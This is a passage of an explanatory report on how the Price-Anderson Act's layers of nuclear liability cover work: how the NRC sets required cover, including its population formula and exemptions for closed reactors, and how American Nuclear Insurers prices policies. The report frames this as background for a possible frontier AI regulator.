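# How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets financial protection requirements under the Price-Anderson Act, and what a frontier AI regulator would need to do differently

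## What is the Price-Anderson Act, and who pays for a reactor accident?

The Price-Anderson Act is the United States law that sets who compensates the public after an accident at a nuclear power plant, and up to what amount. Congress passed it in 1957 as Section 170 of the Atomic Energy Act and has extended it several times, most recently in 2024. After an accident at a large reactor, the operator's private liability insurance pays first. If claims exceed that coverage, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the next part of the cost. For certain smaller reactors, the federal government promises money beyond the reactor's own policy instead. The industry owes nothing above a fixed total, and Congress decides whether to provide more.

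### Why the industry wanted a law first

Until 1954, federal law restricted private companies from holding substantial quantities of fissionable material. The Atomic Energy Act of that year lifted the restriction and created a licensing system, so utilities could in principle build reactors, but they could not insure them adequately. Although a major accident seemed unlikely, claims from one could have exhausted all the insurance then available and left the companies to pay the rest. This history comes from a draft report to Congress by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which now licenses US reactors. The draft accompanies Hanson's *Response Sheet* (2021), the form on which the NRC's chairman voted to approve the report.

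Insurers were also reluctant to cover reactors. An insurer normally prices a risk from a long record of similar cases and pays for the occasional loss out of the premiums from many policies without one. Reactors had no such record, and there were too few of them to spread the risk. Total premiums would be small, while a single loss could be enormous. The insurers therefore formed a pool, in which many companies each cover part of the same policy so that none bears the whole loss. Even so, the most coverage they would offer in 1957 was $60 million.

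Congress had two aims for the Act, according to the NRC staff's *2021 Report to Congress on the Price-Anderson Act* (Doane, 2021). It wanted to ensure there would be money for the public's claims after a catastrophic accident, and to keep the threat of such claims from deterring private companies. The second aim explains why the Act caps liability. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), critics consider the cap an unjustified subsidy, while supporters say victims get a surer and perhaps faster source of money than ordinary lawsuits would give them.

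How badly the industry needed the law is less clear than the official histories suggest. The draft that Hanson approved says that power companies and their suppliers would probably have stayed out of nuclear power without some limit on liability, and it cites testimony to Congress from 1957, 1965, 1985 and 2005. The witnesses spoke for General Electric and for trade bodies such as the Edison Electric Institute and the Nuclear Energy Institute, all of which stood to gain from the cap. They may still have been right, because a manufacturer with many other lines of business had much to lose from a single reactor and comparatively little to gain.

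### The parties, and what the law makes them cover

Congress sets the structure and some of the amounts. The NRC, which took over licensing from the Atomic Energy Commission in 1975, writes the detailed rules and checks that operators, the companies that hold the reactor licences, comply. American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) is the association of insurance companies that writes all US nuclear liability policies.

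An operator must have financial protection, which means a proven ability to pay public liability claims and the cost of investigating, defending and settling them. Operators have always met this requirement by buying insurance, though the law also allows other forms of proof, such as a company's own resources.

Public liability is legal liability to third parties arising from a nuclear incident or a precautionary evacuation. It covers injury, illness, death and property damage, along with the reasonable extra costs of state and local governments that respond. It excludes workers' compensation claims, acts of war and damage to the plant itself. The 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania produced about $71 million in public claims and legal expenses, while cleaning up the damaged reactor cost about $973 million. The NRC now requires separate property insurance of at least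 $1.06 billion per site for cleanup, according to its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. That insurance is outside the Price-Anderson system.

Homeowners near a plant cannot fall back on their own policies, because all US property and liability insurance excludes nuclear accidents. For them the Price-Anderson layers are the insurance:

- **Primary layer:** the private liability policy that the operator buys from ANI, which pays first.
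- **Secondary layer:** cover above the primary layer, for which all large reactors pay together after an accident. A large reactor is a power reactor with a rated capacity of at least 100 megawatts of electricity (MWe). The sum that each one owes is its retrospective premium; the statute also calls it a deferred premium.
- **Federal indemnity:** a promise by the NRC, in a contract called an indemnity agreement, to cover public liability above the operator's required financial protection, up to a limit. In practice it now matters mainly for reactors below 100 MWe and for reactors that universities and federal agencies run.

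Each layer pays only if someone is legally liable, and courts disagree about what makes someone liable. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let two sisters sue over radiation exposure under state standards of care, even if the site's owners had complied with federal safety rules. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in May 2026. Three other appeals courts treat compliance with those rules as a defence, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Leaves Door Open to State-Law-Based Tort Liability for Nuclear Licensees* (2026). A licensee's exposure to claims therefore depends partly on where its site is.

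In 1966 Congress made it easier for victims of the worst accidents to claim compensation. If the NRC declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", meaning a substantial radioactive release beyond the site that has caused or will probably cause substantial damage there, operators lose most of their usual legal defences. A claimant then has to show only an injury or damaged property, the amount of the loss, and that the release caused it, without having to prove negligence.

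### From federal money to industry money

The 1957 Act added $500 million of federal indemnity to the insurers' $60 million, so taxpayers backed almost 90% of the total. That total, $560 million (about $5 billion in 2019 dollars), was also the limit of liability, the most that courts could make all defendants together pay for one incident.

Congress intended the federal share to shrink. Under the 1965 amendments, each dollar of required private coverage above $60 million reduced the federal indemnity by a dollar, so the total stayed the same. But private coverage grew slowly, reaching $74 million in 1966 and $125 million in 1975.

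The 1975 amendments made reactor owners responsible for a secondary layer of coverage. If an accident at any large reactor exhausted the primary layer, owners would owe up to $5 million for each large reactor they had. They paid nothing toward these claims in advance. Each newly licensed reactor increased the industry's share of the coverage by $5 million and reduced the government's share by the same amount.

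The Three Mile Island accident four years later tested only the first layer of the arrangement. *Position Statement #54*, issued in 2024 by the American Nuclear Society, the professional body of nuclear engineers and scientists, says the insurers' representatives reached Harrisburg the day after the accident of 28 March 1979 and opened an office on 31 March. By 2 April they had advanced money to 2,400 people, although nobody had ordered a general evacuation. In 1981 the insurers settled the main lawsuits with $20 million for economic losses within 25 miles of the plant and $5 million for a public health fund. The last litigation ended in 2003.

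The NRC says $140 million of primary cover was available for these payments at the time of the accident, while the draft report to Congress gives $160 million for 1979. The difference is probably because the NRC published the rule raising the figure on 6 April, nine days after the accident began. On either figure, the claims used about half of the primary cover or less. No accident since has come closer to exhausting it, and no operator has ever had to pay a retrospective premium.

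In November 1982 the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor. Eighty premiums of $5 million came to $400 million, and the primary layer added $160 million, so the industry's own cover equalled the $560 million limit. This effectively ended federal indemnity for large operating reactors. Inflation had made the limit easier to reach, since $560 million in 1982 was worth about $1.5 billion in 2019 dollars, less than a third of its 1957 value.

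The 1988 amendments more than reversed the earlier decline in cover. Congress raised the maximum premium from $5 million to $63 million per reactor, a compromise between providing more money for victims and keeping the burden on the industry bearable. It told the NRC to adjust the figure for inflation at least every five years, and it added a surcharge of up to 5 percent in case claims exceeded both layers. Total cover rose to $7.34 billion, or nearly $16 billion in 2019 dollars. The 2005 amendments raised the maximum premium to $95.8 million, mostly to adjust for inflation. They also let an operator count several reactors of 100 to 300 MWe each at one site as a single reactor if their combined capacity is no more than 1,300 MWe.

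Total cover has grown in nominal dollars since 1988, reaching $13.4 billion in October 2020, but it has fallen in real terms. Reactors have closed, and the maximum premium in force in 2019 was worth slightly less after inflation than the 1988 maximum. The primary layer has also shrunk in real terms, from $60 million in 1960 ($518 million in 2019 dollars) to the $450 million that insurers offered from 2017 ($469 million in 2019 dollars).

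In December 2021, with the Act due to expire again, the NRC published its final report, *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), which recommended an extension of only ten years, where twenty had been typical. According to *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, the main reason was the arrival of new reactor designs that Congress might want to treat differently. Congress instead chose forty years, and the Further Consolidated Appropriations Act of 2024 extended the NRC's authority to 31 December 2065, as the Congressional Research Service confirms. That date affects only reactors that have yet to join the system, because a reactor already in it keeps its cover for as long as it operates.

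### Why the supplier of a faulty valve has cover too

A reactor is the work of many companies, and after an accident a lawyer could name dozens of them as defendants. The Act deals with this through what lawyers call economic channelling. Suppliers can still be legally liable, but the operator's cover pays on their behalf. The protection is "omnibus": it extends to anyone who may be liable for the incident, whatever that person's connection with the plant. At Three Mile Island it covered the owners and the operator, the firms that had designed, engineered or maintained the plant, and the vendors of its equipment. (Many other countries use legal channelling, under which the law makes the operator alone liable.)

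Victims can bring a claim to the operator without first working out whose part failed, and suppliers do not each need to insure against a catastrophe. But the threat of paying victims no longer gives suppliers much reason to be careful, so their incentive has to come from their contracts, their reputations and the NRC's safety rules.

Cover on these terms has not reassured every lender. nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), a repost of a Financial Times report of 23 July, describes a dispute over small reactors that Japan has agreed to help finance in Tennessee and Alabama. The Japanese side fears that its lenders, including the state-backed Japan Bank for International Cooperation, might become liable for an accident in the United States. US officials have given oral assurances that they would not, but nobody has yet put the promise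 in legal terms. Omnibus cover seems broad enough to include lenders, but they still want the promise in writing, which suggests that liability was a real deterrent in 1957 and not just a negotiating position.

### What the layers add up to today

The table shows the most the system would pay for one accident at a large reactor. The dollar amounts per site and per reactor are those in force on 13 August 2026, from *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its rules. The NRC's July 2025 count of 95 reactors consists of 94 operating reactors and the closed San Onofre Unit 1 in California, which still participates.

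| Layer | Who pays | Most it can pay for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | ANI's member insurers and their reinsurers, under the operator's policy | $500 million per site |
| Secondary | Owners of the 95 participating reactors, up to $158.0 million for each | About $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of up to 5 percent | The same owners, if claims exceed both layers | About $0.75 billion |
| **Total** | | **About $16.3 billion** |

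The $500 million is a lifetime total for the site and does not reset after each accident, according to ANI's *Insurance*. Constellation owns more US reactors than anyone else. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its accounts, puts the secondary layer's pool at about $15.8 billion per incident and the company's own share at about $3.5 billion. Both figures are consistent with the table once the surcharge is included.

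The count may already be out of date. Palisades, a plant in Michigan, moved from decommissioning back to the NRC's regular oversight in August 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *RIC session addresses reactor restarts*. PRIA's *Palisades Nuclear Plant Gets Regulatory Green Light to Restart*, summarising the NRC's notice, says the plant's return to operation ends its exemption from primary and secondary insurance. One more reactor would add about $166 million.

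A large reactor near a city and one in open country have the same $500 million in primary cover and owe the same maximum premium, whatever their age, design or safety record. Broadly, the $500 million is the amount insurers are willing to sell, and the maximum premium is an amount Congress chose that has since risen with inflation. Does either number reflect an estimate of a given reactor's risk, and does such an estimate enter anywhere else, such as in what the operator pays for its policy? The answer matters for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because a regulator that copied these layers of cover would have to supply any assessment of risk they lack.

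## How does the NRC decide how much cover each reactor must carry?

For a large reactor, the NRC requires the largest amount of cover that ANI offers, and when ANI offers more, the NRC changes its rule to match. The NRC has discretion mainly over smaller reactors, for which it relies mostly on a formula that multiplies a reactor's heat output by a factor for the number of people living nearby. It considers the condition of an individual reactor only after that reactor has closed permanently.

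*Indemnification and limitation of liability* (42 U.S.C. 2210(b)) requires every licensee, by default, to carry as much liability insurance as private insurers will sell. The NRC may accept less if it sets out its criteria in writing, and it may revise those criteria. Congress gave examples of what the criteria might take into account: the cost and terms of insurance, the type, size and location of the activity, "other factors pertaining to the hazard", and the activity's nature and purpose.

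Congress gave the NRC no discretion over the amount for reactors of 100 MWe or more. They must carry "the maximum amount available at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms from private sources", regardless of their location or hazard. The NRC also cannot require a reactor of any size to carry more primary cover than insurers sell. If it thought a particular plant was unusually dangerous, it could tighten the plant's safety requirements, but it could not make the operator buy a bigger policy.

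The NRC turns these standards into dollar amounts in Part 140 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR). The table gives the amounts in force on 15 July 2026, from the eCFR's *Financial Protection Requirements and Indemnity Agreements*. For reactors below the 100 MWe threshold, power is given as heat output in kilowatts or megawatts (kWt or MWt), before a turbine turns part of it into electricity.

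| Licensee | Required cover | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor up to 10 kWt | $1 million | Fixed sum |
| Reactor above 10 kWt, up to 1 MWt | $1.5 million | Fixed sum |
| Most reactors above 1 MWt, up to 10 MWt | $2.5 million | Fixed sum |
| Other reactors below the large-reactor threshold | $4.5 million to $74 million | Heat output and nearby population |
| Large reactor (100 MWe or more) | $500 million, plus the secondary layer | The most that ANI offers |
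| Reactor not yet operating, with fuel already on site | $1 million | Fixed sum |
| Plutonium processing and fuel fabrication plant | $200 million | Fixed sum |
| Uranium enrichment plant | Whatever the NRC considers appropriate | Case by case |

Federal agencies do not have to provide any cover, and neither do nonprofit universities that run reactors for teaching.

A company with several reactors at one location needs only the highest amount of cover that any one of them would require alone, as long as the cover extends to them all. The $500 million for large reactors is therefore an amount per site.

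### Large reactors: matching the insurers' offer

On 15 June 2016 ANI notified the NRC that its maximum cover would rise from $375 million to $450 million on 1 January 2017. *Increase in the Maximum Amount of Primary Nuclear Liability Insurance* (2016), which the NRC published on 30 December, made the new amount compulsory from the same day. ANI wrote on 14 July 2023 that it would offer $500 million from 1 January 2024, and in October the NRC issued a rule with the same title (2023) that raised the amount in 10 CFR 140.11(a)(4) from $450 million to $500 million to match.

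ANI has no fixed schedule for these changes. The increase before these two came in 2010, when the NRC amended the same paragraph (*Increase in the Primary Nuclear Liability Insurance Premium*, 2010).

The NRC did not check whether the extra cover was available "at reasonable cost" in either the 2016 or the 2023 rule. Both times, it quoted that statutory standard and treated ANI's announcement as meeting it, without giving the premium for the new policy, comparing it with any other price, or finding that it was reasonable. The NRC prepared no regulatory analysis, the study in which an agency weighs a rule's costs and benefits. It also skipped the usual public comment period, on the ground that the change was "non-discretionary" and comments could not alter the amount. In the 2023 rule, it denied that it was exercising any discretion at all.

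That reading is convenient, but it makes the word "reasonable" redundant. Congress could have required the maximum amount available without mentioning cost. By adding a condition about cost, it implied that insurers might offer some cover at too high a price for it to be required. If so, someone has to judge whether the price is reasonable, and operators' comments about it could in principle have changed the result.

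The NRC's position has a practical defence. ANI is the only seller, so there is no rival quote to compare with its price, and the NRC is a safety regulator with no particular skill in judging insurance premiums. The argument that the price is reasonable because operators pay it is weaker, since the rule requires them to have the cover.

The answer made little difference in 2024, because the extra $50 million was only about 0.3 percent of the roughly $16.3 billion now available for an accident at a large reactor. The increase mostly changed who would pay. In an accident with claims of $500 million or more, insurers would now pay $50 million that the owners of the other reactors would previously have owed. That would have been about $526,000 for each of the 95 reactors in the secondary layer.

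The same approach would matter more if the insurance market shrank. After a large loss, ANI's members might offer less cover, and the statute would then oblige the NRC to lower its requirement just when the public had most reason to want it higher. Or they might offer the same cover at a much higher price, and the NRC would have to decide what cost is reasonable, with no precedent from either rule. For now, ANI and the companies whose capital backs its policies decide how much cover is affordable.

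The NRC does check that the cover exists. An operator files a copy of its policy, or the policy's summary page, along with a certificate from the insurers that the copy is genuine and the policy is in force. The NRC may ask for proof that the insurers can legally do business in the United States and have a "clear ability to meet their obligations". At least 30 days before a policy ends, the operator must show that it has renewed or replaced the cover. If the NRC finds the cover inadequate, it can suspend or revoke the reactor's licence.

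### Smaller reactors: heat output and neighbours

For reactors below 100 MWe, the NRC can take hazard into account, and to some extent it does. It sets fixed amounts of cover for the smallest reactors, and these amounts increase with power, but far more slowly. A 10 MWt reactor produces a thousand times as much heat as a 10 kWt reactor but needs only two and a half times as much cover.

The formula in 10 CFR 140.12 covers the reactors between these and the large ones. It also covers some reactors of 1 to 10 MWt: test reactors, and those that hold licences under section 104b of the Atomic Energy Act. The formula is:

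x = B × P

Here x is the required cover in dollars, B is the base amount and P is the population factor. The base amount is $185 per kilowatt of heat that the licence allows. Heat is a sensible measure of size because how much radioactive material a reactor's core contains depends roughly on how much heat the core has been producing.

Finding P takes four steps:

1. Draw a circle around the reactor. Its radius in miles is the square root of the reactor's power in MWt.
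2. List every "minor civil division", the Census Bureau's term for townships and similar parts of a county, that lies wholly or partly inside the circle.
3. Divide the population of each division by the square of the distance, to the nearest mile, between the reactor and the division's geographic centre. Any distance below one mile counts as one mile.
4. Add up the results and read off the factor, which runs from 1 for a total of 1,000 or less to 2 for a total above 9,000.

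A 250 MWt reactor has a base amount of 250,000 × $185, or $46.25 million, and a circle with a radius of 15.8 miles. Suppose the circle includes three townships: 3,000 people centred 2 miles away, 8,000 at 4 miles and 40,000 at 12 miles. They contribute 750, 500 and about 278. The smallest township counts the most because it is closest. The total is about 1,528, which gives a factor of 1.2 and required cover of $55.5 million.

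If the same reactor were 5 miles from the centre of a city of 250,000, the city alone would contribute 10,000, so the factor would be 2 and the formula would give $92.5 million. But the NRC caps the requirement under this section at $74 million, so the operator would carry that amount. The next table shows the required cover for a 250 MWt reactor at every level of the factor. The NRC rounds amounts up to the nearest multiple of $100,000.

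| Population total | Factor | Formula gives | Operator must carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 1.0 | $46.25 million | $46.3 million |
| Above 1,000, up to 3,000 | 1.2 | $55.5 million | $55.5 million |
| Above 3,000, up to 5,000 | 1.4 | $64.75 million | $64.8 million |
| Above 5,000, up to 7,000 | 1.6 | $74.0 million | $74.0 million |
| Above 7,000, up to 9,000 | 1.8 | $83.25 million | $74.0 million |
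| Above 9,000 | 2.0 | $92.5 million | $74.0 million |

Location therefore changes the amount of cover required for this reactor by at most about 60 percent. Even without the ceiling, it could only double the amount, because the factor stops at 2. A township of one million people centred 3 miles away would add more than 111,000 to the total, twelve times the level at which the top factor begins, but the operator would need no more cover than at that level.

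The NRC never requires less than $4.5 million under the formula. With a population factor of 1, that minimum applies to any reactor below about 24 MWt, and the ceiling applies from 400 MWt up. With a factor of 2, the required amount varies with reactor power only between about 12 and 200 MWt.

The ceiling was probably set to match the most that private insurers would offer in 1966, which was also $74 million. The amendment history in the eCFR shows a change to this section in June 1967. If so, regulators once required the largest and worst-sited of these reactors to carry all the private insurance available, as the statute still does by default. Insurers now offer almost seven times as much, and consumer prices have risen roughly tenfold, but the ceiling has not changed.

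The population data are older still. The section refers to the 1950 Census "or later data available from the Bureau". This wording does not require newer figures, although the NRC is unlikely to license a reactor today using 76-year-old data.

The formula is a rough guide to how bad an accident could be, based on how much radioactive material is present and how many people live near it. It has no term for the reactor's design, its fuel, the strength of its containment building, or the operator's safety record. It also does not account for how likely an accident is, so two reactors of equal power in the same township need the same cover even if one is ten times more likely to have a serious accident.

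The statute would allow a better measure, since a reactor's design and safety record are plainly "factors pertaining to the hazard". The current measure is crude, but anyone with a map and census data can calculate the requirement in an afternoon, and an operator cannot lower it by commissioning an optimistic risk study.

The required cover therefore jumps at 100 MWe, with no matching change in physical danger. A reactor just below that size never needs more than $74 million of private cover, while one at 100 MWe needs $500 million and must join the secondary layer. Federal indemnity fills much of the gap for the smaller reactor, so the public is better protected than it would be by private cover alone, but taxpayers bear more of the risk.

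### Plants that make or enrich fuel

Part 140 also covers some plants that handle nuclear fuel. A plant that processes plutonium or makes it into fuel needs $200 million of cover, whatever its size or location. The category includes plants licensed to hold as little as 5 kilograms of unsealed plutonium, or to process as little as 1 kilogram.

The $200 million requirement for plutonium plants also looks like an old insurance maximum. In later rules, the NRC attributes a $200 million figure for primary insurance to a June 1989 rule, and the amendment history shows that the same rule changed the section on plutonium plants. When the NRC raised the requirement for large reactors in 2017 and 2024, it left the requirement for plutonium plants unchanged. The statute permits this because only large reactors must carry the maximum. But the NRC did not explain in either rule why $200 million was still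 right for plutonium plants.

Uranium enrichment plants fall under a different section of the Atomic Energy Act, and the NRC has no set figure or formula for their cover. Each plant must carry insurance of the type and in the amounts that the NRC "considers appropriate" to cover claims for injury and property damage. The insurance must cover toxic and explosive hazards as well as radioactive ones, which makes sense for plants that handle uranium in chemically dangerous forms. The operator must prove that it has the insurance before it receives its licence.

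The NRC has more freedom here than anywhere else in Part 140 and gives the least guidance on how it will use that freedom. The section sets no minimum or maximum and lists no factors to consider, so an applicant cannot work out its requirement in advance, and outsiders have no published standard for judging the amount the NRC picks.

### Reactors that have closed

A permanently shut-down reactor is much less dangerous than an operating one, but Part 140 doesn't set a lower amount of cover for it. To carry less, its owner has to ask for an exemption, which the NRC can grant if it finds that the exemption is lawful and in the public interest.

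For example, while the Palisades plant in Michigan was being decommissioned, its owners, two companies in the Holtec group, sought an exemption that would cut their primary cover from $450 million to $100 million and remove them from the secondary layer. At the time, being in that layer meant they could have had to pay up to $131.1 million after an accident at someone else's reactor, according to the NRC notice in InsuranceNewsNet's *Federal Register Extracts*.

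A cut like this makes physical sense because the reactor cannot melt down once workers have removed the fuel for the last time. The main remaining hazard is the pool of water that holds the spent fuel. If the pool drained soon after shutdown, the fuel could heat up until its metal cladding caught fire and released radioactive material. But spent fuel gives off less heat every month. Eventually it would warm so slowly in an empty pool that staff would have many hours to get water back onto it, and later air alone could keep it cool enough. The probability of a very expensive accident therefore falls sharply with time, though smaller accidents remain possible as long as there is radioactive material on the site.

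The legal case is less obvious, since the statute requires the maximum from large reactors and the NRC cannot waive it. One plausible answer is that the requirement applies to facilities "having a rated capacity" of at least 100 MWe, and a plant no longer allowed to run arguably has no capacity. That would put it among the licensees for whom the NRC may set a lower amount based on the hazard.

Such an exemption is the closest the NRC comes to basing a power plant's cover on the danger that plant poses. The result seems inconsistent with the formula for small reactors. Palisades would need $100 million in cover with its fuel out of the core, while a working reactor just under 100 MWe needs at most $74 million, even next to a city.

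When a reactor leaves the secondary layer, the money available after an accident at any remaining reactor falls by one maximum premium. Closing a reactor does not by itself remove it from the layer, which is why San Onofre Unit 1 is still a member.

Palisades' primary requirement rises from $100 million to $500 million now that the NRC has approved its restart, the first for any decommissioning plant.

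The NRC has been trying for years to replace these one-off decisions with a general rule. In March 2022 it proposed *Regulatory Improvements for Production and Utilization Facilities Transitioning to Decommissioning*, which included changes to Part 140. It later drafted the text of a final rule under the same title. One stated goal was to reduce the need for exemptions, and the NRC's cost-benefit analysis includes a section on insurance for offsite damage. But the regulations in force on 15 July 2026 still had no separate amount for closed reactors. A newer NRC rulemaking also deals with decommissioning, according to PRIA's *NRC's Routine Nuclear Plant License Tweaks*.

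### The 2026 rules for new reactor types

The NRC amended Part 140 on 30 March 2026 as part of a much larger change that created a new route to a reactor licence, 10 CFR Part 53. The NRC describes this route as "risk-informed, performance-based, and technology-inclusive". A developer using it can base more of its safety case on estimates of how its own design would behave, and does not have to follow rules written for conventional water-cooled reactors.

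For the new route, the NRC mainly updated the references in Part 140. It added Part 53 to the lists of licences that the insurance rules apply to, so a reactor with a Part 53 licence needs the same cover as any other reactor of its size. The rules still use the $185 rate, the $74 million ceiling and the 1950 Census. A developer can now use a detailed risk estimate to show that a new design is safe enough to license, but that estimate does not affect how much insurance the reactor must carry.

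The NRC proposed a second new route, Part 57, on 1 May 2026 in *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), and took comments until 15 June. The proposal is meant to keep safety and security requirements "commensurate with the potential hazards" of these reactors, and it would amend Part 140, among other regulations. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the route is meant for reactors of 100 MWe or smaller, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC introduces microreactor regulatory framework*. Reactors below 100 MWe would therefore fall under the fixed sums or the formula, while a reactor of exactly 100 MWe would fall under the large-reactor rule, which starts at that figure.

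Under the proposal, developers could also seek approval for whole fleets of identical reactors. If a company put many of them in one place, that would expose a weakness in the present insurance rules. Suppose it runs ten 10 MWt reactors at a remote site. Under the rule for shared locations, it needs only the amount required for one of them, $2.5 million. A single 100 MWt reactor on the same land, producing the same total heat, would need $18.5 million. The company would not belong to the secondary layer in either case.

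Counting only one reactor is reasonable if an accident in one cannot affect the others, as designers of small reactors often argue. It is much less reasonable if a single cause, such as an earthquake or a shared manufacturing fault, could damage several at once. The 2011 tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. Identical reactors from one production line would be especially likely to share a fault, and a formula based only on power and population cannot account for that.

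Little of the current overhaul concerns insurance for reactors, as two other proposals show. *Modernizing Materials Licensing* would amend Part 140 together with Parts 40 and 70, the regulations under which enrichment plants are licensed. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* describes a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's regulations under a presidential order. It would change the rules on where reactors may be built and how the NRC supervises them, but it does not list Part 140 among the regulations it would amend.

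## How does American Nuclear Insurers price the primary layer?

ANI rates each reactor on six characteristics, of which size and location usually matter most. Its underwriters then use judgment to turn the ratings into a price. In 2025 the average site with one reactor paid about $1.1 million a year for its $500 million policy. ANI refunds part of each premium ten years after collecting it, and the size of the refund depends on the whole industry's claims. The NRC tells operators how much coverage to buy but leaves the price to ANI.

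### Who bears the risk

American Nuclear Insurers is a voluntary joint underwriting association, founded in 1956 under another name. It is not an insurance company. Its staff issue policies, collect premiums, inspect plants and handle claims, while its member companies provide the cover. Each member agrees to pay a fixed share of any loss, up to a maximum for each policy, and receives a matching share of the premiums after expenses. If one member fails to pay, the others do not have to cover its share.

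ANI had 23 members in 2019, according to Arceneaux and colleagues, whose account of the insurance market relies mostly on information from ANI. The members had a combined surplus (assets minus liabilities) of more than $300 billion. Paying the full limit on one site's policy, then $450 million, would have used about 0.15 percent of that surplus. The members could therefore afford to offer more cover, and the limit mainly reflects how much they are willing to risk on a single event.

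The pool used to spread its risk much more thinly among its members. Eleven years after the pool began, McClure's *A Review of Nuclear Energy Insurance* recorded that 138 shareholder-owned insurers and 105 mutual insurers had jointly offered the original $60 million. That averages about $247,000 per company, and foreign reinsurers, which insure other insurers, carried part of the risk. In 2019, each member kept an average of almost $13 million of the risk on every full-limit policy.

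In 2019 the members kept 66 percent of the risk, passed 27.1 percent to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) and passed 6.9 percent to reinsurers around the world. On a $450 million policy, those shares come to $297 million, $122 million and $31 million. NEIL is a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, and its policyholders are nuclear operators. The nuclear industry therefore bears more than a quarter of the risk covered by private insurance in the primary layer.

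ANI in turn reinsures part of NEIL's property insurance for US reactors, so an accident that both injured the public and wrecked the plant could cost ANI's members money on both the liability and the property coverage.

Insurers have joined and left ANI as their view of the risk changed. ANI had 58 members in 1998, 47 of them in the nuclear liability programme. Membership has since fallen, partly because of mergers. Several companies also left after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because ANI's policies cover terrorism, and one left after the Fukushima accident, although ANI had not insured that plant. The remaining members took on more risk. In 1998, members kept only 31.1 percent of the risk on each policy, but they kept all of the $75 million added to the limit in 2017.

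ANI can offer terrorism cover in the private layer because the federal government reimburses it for large terrorism losses above a deductible. If the reimbursement programme ended, ANI would probably replace the separate limits for terrorism with a single limit shared by the whole industry, as it did after the 2001 attacks.

### Six characteristics and a lot of judgment

ANI has insured reactors since 1958 and still has too few losses to set premiums from past claims. Its underwriters instead compare reactors with one another and try to charge more for those that seem to present more risk. They consider six characteristics:

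| Characteristic | What the underwriters look at |
|---|---|
| Type | Whether the reactor uses boiling water, pressurized water or gas |
| Use | Power, testing, training or research |
| Size | Heat output in MWt |
| Location | Population density and property values within a given radius |
| Containment | Whether the reactor is fully contained |
| Operating history | Radioactive releases, performance with regulators, abnormal events |

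A reactor's size and location typically affect its premium the most, partly because they vary the most. Large commercial reactors in the U.S. all generate power, and nearly all are one of two water-cooled types housed in full containment buildings, so type, use and containment account for little of the difference in their premiums.

Like ANI, the NRC uses heat output and nearby population in its formula for smaller reactors. ANI also considers the value of property around the plant and compares each reactor's operating history with those of the other reactors it insures. It gives a credit for a good record and adds a surcharge for a poor one.

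A reactor's size and location mostly measure how much harm an accident could do. Operating history is the main pricing factor that reflects how likely an accident is. Operators of two reactors of the same size in similar places will therefore tend to pay similar premiums unless the reactors' operating histories differ.

A data centre next to a nuclear plant can increase the plant's premium, according to Seth Breitmaier, ANI's director of specialty risk engineering, on *The Atomic Effect* (2026), a podcast from the insurance broker Willis Towers Watson. An expensive building nearby would add to the claims after a release, even though it does not make the reactor more likely to fail.

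How ANI treats earthquakes and storms is less clear. Arceneaux and colleagues list seismology and meteorology among the factors underwriters consider when assessing a location. Breitmaier said ANI's engineers handle natural hazards separately from underwriting, though their findings can still change the premium. The practice may have changed since 2021, or one of the descriptions may be simplified.

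ANI gave the NRC this list without a formula for combining the items, and it describes underwriting judgment as the "predominant factor". An operator that wants to know why its premium is 20 percent higher than another's therefore has to ask ANI, whereas anyone can recalculate the amount of cover that the NRC requires from a small reactor.

ANI charges a flat premium where it sees no basis for telling sites apart. For example, it sells a separate policy for claims by nuclear workers against companies other than their own employers, such as when a contractor's employee sues the plant's operator. In 2019 the premium for this policy was $67,000 for every reactor.

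New reactor designs are hard to price because there are few similar reactors to compare them with. Breitmaier said that new technologies bring new kinds of exposure but are not necessarily riskier, and that ANI insured earlier forms of some supposedly new designs decades ago. Unfamiliar designs take longer to review. ANI's view of the risk does not depend on which route a developer takes to an NRC licence, at least for the two established routes he discussed.

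### What the inspectors look for

ANI's engineers have two aims when they inspect a site, according to Breitmaier: to make a claim less likely, and to make sure ANI can defend against one. For the main liability policy, they look at:

- monitoring of groundwater and of routine releases to the environment;
- fire protection;
- storage and shipping of radioactive material;
- emergency response.

For the workers' policy, they concentrate on radiation protection, including training and the measurement of each worker's dose.

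Most of these programmes concern everyday operation more than preventing a meltdown. Good groundwater records, for example, could help show a jury that a plant did not contaminate a neighbour's well. To judge whether a new operator is ready, ANI follows the NRC's evaluations and, when it can get them, those of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's safety body.

If the engineers find a problem, ANI expects the licence holder to fix it, even if someone else runs the site. Hazards that are not properly addressed can raise the site's premium by raising its "engineering rating factor", an adjustment based on the engineers' assessment. They can also affect whether ANI will insure the site. Breitmaier did not say how large the adjustment can be or how often ANI has applied it.

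Refusing cover would be far more serious than charging more for it. A reactor's licence depends on this cover and ANI is the only seller, so a refusal could in practice stop a project that the NRC considered safe, unless the operator found another acceptable way to prove that it could pay. But the threat of refusal would do little to deter ordinary faults such as poor record-keeping, because nobody would expect ANI to close a billion-dollar plant over them.

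Insurers once had a more targeted power over reactors. McClure describes a clause in the pools' property policy that let the insurer suspend cover immediately if an inspector found a dangerous machine or pressure vessel and the owner refused to take it out of service. That policy covered the plant itself, a type of insurance ANI stopped selling directly in the late 1990s. NEIL has since taken over that business, so the insurer with the most to lose from a damaged reactor is now a mutual owned by the operators.

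### What operators pay, and what they get back

Insurers often express a price as a rate on line, the yearly premium divided by the amount of cover. The next table gives the average premiums for the full $450 million of cover in 2019.

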